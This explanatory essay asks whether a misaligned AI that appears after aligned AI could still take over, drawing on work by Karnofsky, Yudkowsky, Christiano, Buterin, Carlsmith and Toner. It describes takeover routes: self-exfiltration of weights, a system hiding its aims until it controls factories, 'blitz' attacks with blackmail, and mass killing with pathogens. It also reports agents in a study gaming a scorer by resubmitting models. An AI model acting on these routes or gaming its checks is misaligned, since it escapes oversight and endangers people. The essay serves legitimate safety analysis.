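# Could misaligned AI still take over a world already transformed by aligned AI?

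## What does it mean for aligned AI to come first?

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most of the debate about it concerns whether developers can give the first very capable systems the goals they intend. If they succeed, people can use those systems to repair software, prepare for epidemics, protect power grids and advise governments. Other developers keep working in the meantime, and one of them may later build a system with the wrong goals. That system would start out in a world that the earlier AI had already changed, and it may or may not still be able to take over.

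An aligned AI system, as defined here, reliably tries to do what its legitimate overseers intend. A misaligned system pursues goals that its overseers did not intend and would reject. Alignment is separate from ability, so an aligned system can lose a fight and a misaligned one can be incompetent. The early aligned systems are the first AI systems able to transform research and the economy, which the question assumes are aligned.

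That assumption covers only those systems. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, he pictures developers making misalignment as unlikely as they can in particular systems with particular uses, then facing the problem again with more capable systems. In this picture, one laboratory can run a well-aligned system while a less patient rival trains a misaligned one. The rival's system would be a late entrant, meaning a misaligned system that becomes dangerously capable after the early aligned systems are in use.

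Hardening means changing systems in advance so that attacks on them fail or do less damage. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, groups it with defense and deterrence. His examples are aligned systems that find and patch security holes before a misaligned system can use them, and monitoring tools that let companies and governments spot dangerous activity. He adds that a misaligned system seeking money or influence has to compete for them with aligned systems already in the market, which lowers its chances and perhaps its readiness to try. All this depends on the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, staying at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones, a condition he calls a moving target.

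Takeover needs a more precise definition, because people often use the word for any AI disaster. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) treat it as a threshold after which people can, by definition, no longer stop the AI. Defensive AI can then help by delaying the threshold or removing it. AI with roughly human abilities could be enough to cross it. Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that such systems could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and could win if they acted together.

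Destruction without control is a separate outcome from takeover. If a misaligned system provoked a nuclear war that wrecked the data centers it runs on, billions might die, but no AI would control what came next. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he rates deliberate and irreversible disempowerment by AI as much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive technology. Loss of control is also broader than takeover. According to ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report*, which describes the latest international expert report on AI, the term covers any case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. A rogue program running undetected on rented servers would qualify, even if it never governed anything.

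### An example with dates

The dates here are invented, but the intervals fit Karnofsky's scenario, in which a leading company has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI.

- January 2029: a leading laboratory finishes a system that can do most of the work of its own researchers. Tests persuade its staff and outside inspectors that the system is aligned.
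- March 2029: the laboratory sets thousands of copies to work on defense. Some search widely used software for flaws and write repairs, and others help governments with vaccines and disease detection.
- April 2029 to June 2030: software companies ship most of the repairs quickly. Many hospitals and water utilities install them late, and a few never do. The laboratory trains a stronger successor.
- July 2030: a reckless actor, meaning a developer, state or group that builds or runs powerful AI without adequate safeguards, starts using a system about as good as the one from January 2029.
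- October 2030: the reckless actor's system, which has picked up goals nobody intended, copies itself out of its builders' data center and starts to pursue them.

The head start is the time between when defenders first use a capability and when a reckless actor first uses it. Here it runs from March 2029 to July 2030, or sixteen months. The defenders get three more months because the misaligned system does not act immediately. Each capability has its own head start. Defenders might have AI that finds software flaws long before anyone has AI that designs viruses, and a rival might catch up faster on one than on the other.

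By July 2030 the reckless actor has matched the laboratory's first system but not its successor. Karnofsky notes that his own interval likewise measures only how long it takes someone to match the leader's first transformative systems. The leader keeps trying to stay ahead, so the contest can last much longer than two years. He divides it into three phases. In the first, no one yet has powerful AI that is safe enough to help. The second begins when such systems become available and people use them to lower the risk from other actors' systems. In the third, a world run by misaligned AI is no longer a serious worry. A late entrant arrives in the second phase, or in what people wrongly believed was the third.

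The last step in the example could go quickly or slowly. otto.barten and Martin describe a patient system that works its way into the economy and perhaps the armed forces, hides its aims, and strikes only after it gains control of factories. They also describe a "blitz" that starts inside the laboratory, when a system with less foresight attacks whatever is already weak, such as power grids, financial networks and people it can blackmail. They think a system might take this gamble because it expects its developers to replace it, or because it overrates its chances. Waiting has a particular disadvantage for a late entrant, since the repairs continue and the aligned systems improve in the meantime.

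### Where a late entrant could come from

The simplest way for misaligned AI to appear after aligned AI is through a careless developer. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of his scenario, that the most direct way of training very capable AI, with human feedback on many kinds of tasks, produces systems that would try to overpower humanity. He also assumes that punishing visible bad behavior mostly teaches a system to wait until it can succeed. A developer who didn't share these assumptions could train such a system, watch it behave well and release it in good faith. Karnofsky does not claim to have measured either effect, but they would need to hold at only one developer for misaligned AI to appear this way.

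Theft or open release can shorten the head start sharply, because the new owner skips most of the development. In the example above, a theft in April 2029 would cut it from sixteen months to one. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further. Karnofsky worries about an incautious actor obtaining the weights of a powerful model that its developer has not yet managed to align. Weights from an aligned model are not safe either. He reports, from one casual conversation with an AI researcher, that training a model to refuse dangerous requests may be fairly easy, and that training the refusals away may be easy too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes strong security around weights, so that reckless actors cannot steal them, and limits on the open release of the most powerful models, so that malicious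 actors cannot remove the protections.

Hostile states have more money and chips than thieves, and Karnofsky expects some governments to look for ways to use advanced technology to seize power from others even after the danger of misalignment has fallen. Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, describes a version of this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Developers learn to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) that follows its owner's orders. The technology spreads, and eventually one owner orders a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks that whoever strikes first probably wins, and that the worst owners will be the least reluctant to strike.

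If an AI system conquers the world on its owner's orders, a human ends up in power, so this is not AI takeover as defined above, though defenders would face many of the same attacks. The hostile state produces a late entrant in the strict sense when it loses control of its own system, which haste and secrecy make more likely.

The fourth origin is a careful laboratory whose training run goes wrong. Karnofsky calls the danger from a laboratory's own systems "action risk" and the danger that others will deploy theirs "inaction risk". A laboratory that has built aligned systems still faces action risk, because it needs stronger successors to defend against rivals. He says there could be many rounds of this, each another chance to train a system with the wrong goals. In this case the head start may give little protection, because the misaligned system would be the leading developer's newest model.

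### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, thinks a head start is nearly worthless unless someone uses it to do one very large thing. In a September 2021 written exchange with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, he started from a best case in which only a very few actors have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years after it becomes possible. A group that small can decide not to scale its systems up to the point where they destroy the world. After that period, too many actors have code that would destroy the world if any of them turned up its intelligence.

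The risk of disaster grows with the number of actors who have such code. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of using it disastrously. The chance of getting through a year without disaster is then about 94 percent with three actors and about 36 percent with fifty. Disaster can therefore be likely even when nearly every actor shows restraint.

Yudkowsky concluded that whoever has AGI first must use it to keep the world from being destroyed when others catch up. This would take a pivotal act, which is one decisive use of AI that stops anyone else from building a world-ending system. His stock example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He says he does not plan to do this and that it would not be the easiest pivotal act to align an AI to perform. He uses it to convey how much power the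 real act would take and how far outside acceptable politics it would be.

The glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong defines a pivotal act more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Changing the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal, but dealing 1 percent slower or raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would not. The definition is deliberately narrow so that people can't apply the label to work that is merely useful. Few people seem to have noticed this, since most who use the term picked it up from context, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*.

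Yudkowsky gives two reasons why a weak and safe system could not stop every other AI project. First, if such a feat did not require superintelligence, people could perform it today, and he knows of none that they could. Second, he thinks some abilities can't be separated. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. Similarly, he thinks a system able to stop every other AI project would have abilities that make it deadly if its goals were wrong. Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which AI speeds up alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that this was more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, since the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. He did allow that if a machine that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, he would drop everything else to pursue it.

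The first reason is weaker than it looks. People may be unable to do something today because it needs superhuman insight, or only because it needs more skilled labor than exists. Checking all the world's important software for flaws is the second kind of task, and a million copies of a merely competent system could do much of it. Yudkowsky could reply that fixing software still leaves other developers free to build whatever they like, and by the measure of the card deck he would be right. Christiano rejects that measure because he thinks many smaller uses of aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger even if none of them is pivotal.

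A reader raised a related objection to Herd's scenario, arguing that if the first to attack wins, a pivotal act must also be feasible because both require the same capabilities. Herd accepted this, but he worries that decent people will hesitate to take the opportunity while worse people act without hesitation.

### Three separate questions

The dispute over pivotal acts mixes up questions that can have different answers. One is whether a late entrant will appear, which depends on how many actors can build, steal or retrain a dangerous system and on how long the danger lasts. A pivotal act is meant to prevent a late entrant from existing. Hardening does little to prevent that. It is meant to limit what a late entrant can do, on the assumption that someone will eventually build one.

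Another question is whether the late entrant, once it exists, can take over. Yudkowsky treats the two questions as one, because in his account a world with too many AGI projects is about to end. But a misaligned newcomer could exist and still fail to take over if early aligned systems can change the world enough to stop it. What follows is mainly about whether they can.

The last question is whether a late entrant can do grave harm short of takeover. LessWrong's entry describes a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians, but humanity buries the dead and carries on. A late entrant with no chance of taking over could do far more harm, for instance with a pathogen, and a world safe from takeover might still suffer the worst disaster in its history. Such harm affects the risk of takeover when it changes the order of events. An attack that gained the attacker no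 power by itself would do this if it disabled the aligned systems or killed the people who run them.

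## Why might early aligned AI leave no room for a later takeover?

The case for optimism rests on the order in which AI abilities are likely to arrive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that weaker systems will come before any that can build nanotechnology and overpower humanity with it. By the time such a powerful system exists, he argues, the weaker ones will either have killed people in less exotic ways or have radically advanced human research. If the early systems are aligned, we should expect the second outcome, and a misaligned system that arrived later would face people who already have AI-designed medicines, software and machines.

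Christiano gives two reasons for expecting this order. First, developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and he thinks this training would eliminate any system that hid its best abilities. A system that can design nanotechnology should therefore have visible predecessors that did something slightly easier. Second, he expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, getting gradually better at it without crossing any crucial threshold. AI that can double the pace of AI research could then greatly speed up alignment research too. Yudkowsky, as Christiano reads him, expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else. If Yudkowsky is right, aligned systems may have almost no time between becoming strong enough to help and being overtaken by later systems.

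Even if Christiano is right about the order, the steps could follow one another quickly. He expects years at most, and possibly months, between AI having a large effect on the world and the world becoming unrecognizable. He also thinks misaligned AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, and is optimistic only about how much aligned AI can reduce that danger.

### Many small reductions in risk

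Christiano names three ways aligned systems can guard against a misaligned system that does not exist yet. They can advance alignment research, so that fewer developers build one by accident. They can demonstrate the danger, so that fewer are willing to risk building one. They can use up free energy, his term for unused opportunities that a misaligned AI could exploit to grow quickly.

Christiano doubts that people will agree about the danger before it is already serious, which is why demonstrations matter. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) suggests that researchers could deliberately train a model to show a dangerous pattern of behavior while keeping it too weak to do harm. They could also manipulate a model's internal workings so that it seems to the model that it has a chance to seize power, and watch what it does. Aligned AI could help produce and explain such evidence.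 Karnofsky warns that news of what the best systems can do may also make incautious developers race harder, so a demonstration could shorten the head start it was meant to protect.

All of this could happen through many small measures rather than one pivotal act. In the earlier illustration, fifty actors with a 2 percent yearly risk each left the world about a 36 percent chance of getting through a year. Suppose that ten separate measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. Together they cut each actor's risk to about 0.2 percent, and the world's chance of getting through the year rises to about 90 percent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He points out that many people and AI systems could each contribute a part without any one of them doing something dramatic. The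 calculation assumes that the measures reach all fifty actors, but the most reckless ones are the hardest to reach.

Using up free energy, by contrast, limits a misaligned system that someone has already built. Suppose such a system escapes with one copy of its weights. It needs chips to run more copies, money to rent those chips, and people or machines to act for it. In a world without other advanced AI, it could break into badly defended servers and earn money by undercutting human workers. After a few years of aligned AI, many owners would have secured their servers, and competition would have pushed the price of online work down toward the cost of running the chips. The system could still cover its costs by working online, but it would find it much harder to get rich.

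Carlsmith lists "eating free energy", which means taking up opportunities that a misaligned AI could otherwise exploit, among the uses of safe AI. He doubts, however, that people worried about safety should put their effort there first. One possible reason is that companies will take the profitable opportunities anyway, though they would earn little by securing an abandoned server.

### One percent against ninety-nine

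Christiano had already described this competition more formally in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. One might hope that humans would then decide how at least 99 percent of the universe's resources get used.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued for this by imagining the humans divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties can expect equal shares, so the humans can expect 99 percent between them.

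The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the easiest case, because if a misaligned AI finds a good way to make it, an aligned AI can do the same and give its owner the proceeds. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and does not imply spying. Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies by the same kind of planning that the misaligned AI uses, without having to watch it.

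Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, wondered how humans would come to hold 99 percent of resources. In the scenarios he usually worried about, nobody solves alignment and misaligned AI ends up with most of the resources. The one route he could see was that people mostly solve alignment and then build a misaligned system by accident or malice. That system would be a late entrant, so the 99 percent example fits this question better than it fits most discussions of AI risk.

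The symmetry has to cover growth rates as well as starting size. Suppose a misaligned AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and doubles them every three months, while everyone else's double once a year. It gains three doublings a year on the rest of the world and needs between six and seven to catch up, so it would hold half of everything in a little over two years. If both sides double at the same rate, it stays at 1 percent. Using up free energy is one way to keep the two rates close.

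Taylor's argument also holds only if the parties are competing over a fixed total. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, noted that in the real world the total can be reduced, so a small party can bargain by threatening to destroy what the large party values. But Christiano observes that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying what the minority does, an option the symmetry argument leaves out.

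### Where the symmetry could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers failure to align AI the most important, but the question here assumes that the early systems are aligned. Most of the others do not depend much on when the misaligned AI appears. For example, humans need food and air, which an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten. Some goals may be easier to win support for than others, and institutions may pursue aims that none of their members hold. Three of the eleven depend more on timing.

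A late misaligned AI might find it easier to coordinate than people do. Systems with simple, explicit goals could agree on a compromise and pool their resources at once, while people who want flexible influence must first work out how to govern whatever they produce together. Christiano thinks people have adequate tools for this, such as dividing the proceeds fairly, voting, or holding a lottery for control. But people have to set these up in advance. A late entrant made of many copies of one system might need no such preparation, so it would gain most by arriving while its opponents were still negotiating.

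People also want things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose a misaligned AI holds 1 percent of resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans hold 99 percent and spend a tenth of theirs. The AI's 1 percent then competes with 9.9 percent, and the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that the majority could recover, for instance by taxing savers. People could also put less effort into defense than the AI puts into attack, because after years without an attack they may prefer to spend the money on something else.

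The third is value drift, in which later generations want different things from earlier ones. Christiano worries about this less than about AI, partly because he sees a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing control to the next generation optional. Drift hardly matters if aligned AI has only a short head start, but it matters more if misaligned AI arrives decades later, when the people in charge may no longer see the point of the original precautions.

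Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Of 23 readers who recorded a probability that this conclusion was right, 18 chose a figure below 50 percent, and the median was 28 percent. They were a small, self-selected group, and they were judging the assumption in general. It is more likely to hold against a late entrant, because humans already have aligned AI and most of the resources.

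### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, argued in the comments that the quality that makes aligned AI safe may also make it a poor competitor. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it helps people stay in control and correct its mistakes, and he had described such an AI as serving its user's short-term preferences. But people misjudge what will matter later, and an AI that respects those misjudgments will do worse than one that plans decades ahead for a fixed goal.

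Dai compared the position to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A human player may know that the opponent is taking the better squares and be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to hand every move to a chess engine that plays directly to win, and then the human's own views about how to play no longer count.

Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he had meant something broader than an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. His examples were to make the user money and keep the user in control of it, or to acquire flexible influence that the user can direct later. He also meant the preferences a person would have after reflection, so the AI need not repeat every mistake in the person's current thinking. If the user would expect a rival's resources to prove more useful than their own, the AI serves the user by pursuing the same resources.

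Dai objected that a user may know in general that rivals are gathering better resources and still have no way to match them while keeping control. Christiano said he would not have much time to continue, and they did not resolve the question.

The disagreement is about how much people are willing to delegate to aligned systems. If these systems must wait for a person to understand each step, a misaligned AI that arrives later can act many times before they respond. They can respond at machine speed when people give them broad tasks, such as keeping a power grid running under any attack. Christiano's answer works best with broad tasks, but a hidden flaw in an aligned system would also do the most damage in those tasks.

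### When only one side improves

Some scenarios end in AI takeover because they assume that defenders stay about as capable as they are today. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises this objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), about a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 fills the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

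He applies similar reasoning to software, where he expects defenders to eventually have the advantage, and to persuasion, where people could use their own AI to check what a more capable one tells them. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. He does not promise that people would come through a war with such an AI unharmed.

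Buterin is defending a harder position than the one considered here, because his attacker, Consensus-1, is the most capable system in its world. If people with the second-best AI could hold off the best, people with the best AI should be able to hold off a system that has only just caught up with their old one. This argument carries over only if they have installed the defenses. Buterin's own defense also requires that local authorities run physical security without being controlled by the attacker, that the attacker can't hack all their defenses at once, and that it doesn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to resist. He concedes that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline by today's standards, and he calls his arguments speculative.

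Buterin disagrees with other optimists about whether a large lead is good. He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, because nobody can then check that actor if its AI turns out to be misaligned, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely. Karnofsky wants cautious developers to keep dangerous information, especially model weights, away from incautious ones. Spreading capabilities gives more people the means to defend themselves, but it also lets a reckless actor build something dangerous sooner. Which effect is larger depends on whether most users would use their AI for defense.

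### Using AI for defense on purpose

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers will collectively be able to contain incautious ones at any given time, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He thinks cautious developers will have to act to achieve this. One of his proposals is defensive deployment, in which a developer holds its systems back until they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then urgently puts them to use. Waiting longer would give up part of the cautious developers' head start.

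He admits the rule is hard to follow. A developer must weigh action risk against inaction risk, and it will be tempted to conclude that its own system is the safer one. Ordinary commercial incentives also won't produce enough of the needed work. For example, a company has reason to protect its model from common criminals, but much less to pay for security that would stop a determined government.

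Carlsmith describes the same effort as a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next system safe, measure its risks and hold back when they should. This gives them safe access to stronger AI, which can help in the same ways. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he warns that it will probably do neither if safety work stays limited to "slow, scarce humans" while AI takes over making AI more capable.

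Carlsmith thinks the best time for this defensive work is a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. A developer with a limited ability to pause should save its pause for this period, when AI can use the extra months. He is unsure whether the sweet spot will exist or whether developers will stay in it for long. The abilities that speed up AI development may also arrive well before those that help with safety. If so, the leading developer's head start would shrink, or its systems would become dangerous, before the defensive work had properly begun.

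One reader objected that Carlsmith's simple model follows a single developer, while survival depends on what every developer can build and what each can make safe. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this complication in his previous essay and left it out for simplicity. The complication is central to whether a later takeover is possible, because a rival developer may be the one that makes the fatal mistake.

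### A test of automated alignment research

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to train bad behavior out of other models. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship program, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

They worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time:

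- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a model to do something harmful
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
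- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, several agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours searching for a fix in parallel and sharing results. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model on one chip for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not use test questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

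A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed. A model that rose from 40 to 85 percent on a test gained 45 of a possible 60 points, closing 75 percent of the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on only one test.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly persisted under Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

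Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures the humans tackled, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the humans $150. But the comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the humans could not. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. The human figure is an average over six researchers, though, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

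The last experiment comes closest to what the optimists need, which is trusted AI aligning a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could not serve as an independent check. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

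Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". A rare or new kind of failure may have no test, so an agent would have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only during days of independent work, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers worry that alignment would then advance more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, Carlsmith's safety loop would fall behind the capability loop it has to outpace.

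Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from these attempts. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

Honest mistakes could be harder to deal with than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing case that the next system is safe while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. According to the paper, this could happen without sabotage, because alignment includes many tasks with no clear standard of success. Audits can fail too. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release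 checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

The study therefore supports a modest version of the alignment-research route. AI can already find fixes for known problems that take little work to apply, which helps with developers who neglect safety only because it takes too much work. These fixes don't stop a thief who wants to remove the safeguards. Karnofsky would still be nervous if making AI safe added only 10 percent to the work, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

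### The case as five premises

The optimistic case depends on all of the following conditions. If one fails, a misaligned AI that arrives later gets an opening, though it may still be unable to use it.

1. **Defenders lead.** They get the important capabilities before reckless actors do, and early enough to use them.
2. **They convert the lead into deployed defenses.** A repair that no one installs, or a vaccine that no one manufactures, does not count.
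3. **The defenses cover every route sufficient for takeover.** Secure software is not enough if a late entrant can win with a pathogen, or by persuading the people in charge.
4. **The late entrant is not so strong as to defeat them.** It may arrive with better methods than the early systems had, or grow much faster than everyone else.
5. **The early systems stay aligned.** This has to remain true of their successors too, including those that AI helped to design and test.

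## How long a head start would defenders have?

The first premise is that defenders get each important capability early enough to use it. Let L be the defenders' head start on one capability, in months. Let D be the hardening time, the months they need to find the weaknesses that the capability exposes, fix them and roll out the fixes. Defenders are ready only if D is smaller than L.

The time defenders need to deploy a defense depends on who has to act. A phone maker can update most of its handsets within weeks, but a water utility with decades-old control equipment would need much longer.

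### How much is still exposed when the attacker arrives

Defenses rarely reach every system at once, so a head start of L months may still leave some unprotected. If the unprotected share halves every h months, 2^(−L/h) of systems remain unprotected when the head start ends. With a six-month head start, that is 12.5 percent if h = 2 and 71 percent if h = 12.

| Head start (L) | h = 2 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
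|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% | 79% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 50% | 71% |
| 18 months | 0.2% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 30 months | under 0.01% | 3% | 18% |

The same formula gives D for any tolerable level of exposure. Cutting the unprotected share to 5 percent takes a little over four halvings, which is 8.6 months if h = 2 and about 52 months if h = 12. A six-month head start is too short in both cases. Whether 5 percent is the right target depends on what the attacker needs. A misaligned AI looking for computers to run copies of itself could use any exposed machine, but one trying to black out a particular country needs that country's grid to be exposed.

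The table is somewhat optimistic, because rollout can't start until someone has found the flaw and written a fix. If that takes two of the six months, the exposed share rises to 25 percent for h = 2 and 79 percent for h = 12. The halving time also tends to grow, since careful owners act first, leaving those who install updates late or never.

Defenders need a new head start for each new AI capability, because software that is safe from an AI that finds single flaws may not be safe from one that chains several flaws into an attack. Suppose that a new capability arrives every four months, that reckless actors get each one six months after defenders do, and that hardening against each takes eight months. The world is then exposed for two months out of every four, even though defenders always get each capability first. This assumes that defenders have enough people and computers to work on two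 capabilities at once. If they don't, a backlog builds up and hardening takes longer for each new capability.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period between the best models gaining a capability and anyone being able to get it an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. She argues that training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster, she writes, can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a shorter interval. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models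 small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year or less.

A rule meant to keep a fixed capability from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, therefore has to cover more people and machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She thinks indefinite restriction would fail and would damage freedom. She prefers to accept that the capability will spread and to use the buffer for defense. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged societies to reduce the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

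An adaptation buffer can be longer than L, because it begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025, Toner believed that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, since OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If people foresee a capability six months before any model has it and then have a six-month head start, they get twelve months for work that does not require the new AI, such as training staff at utilities, stockpiling protective equipment or expanding disease monitoring.

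Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A late entrant has something in common with both cases. An adaptation buffer helps at first, because the newcomer's abilities resemble those of systems that defenders have already studied. It helps much less if the newcomer then improves beyond anything they have seen.

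### Measured lags between today's models

Nobody can yet measure the lag between transformative systems. The usual substitute is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take to match the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Once an open-weight model has a capability, any reckless actor with enough chips can use it too.

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores from repeated resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open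 model as having caught up if it outscored the closed model in at least 5 percent of them. This test is generous to open models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required a strictly higher score.

Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may lower the models' scores.

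More recent figures show that the answer depends heavily on when the lag is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No open model had beaten it by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. A release-day figure measures defenders' head start on the new model's most advanced abilities. They will have had its lesser abilities for longer.

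General scores are a weak guide to how well a model can carry out any one kind of attack, and only hacking has been measured well. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months.

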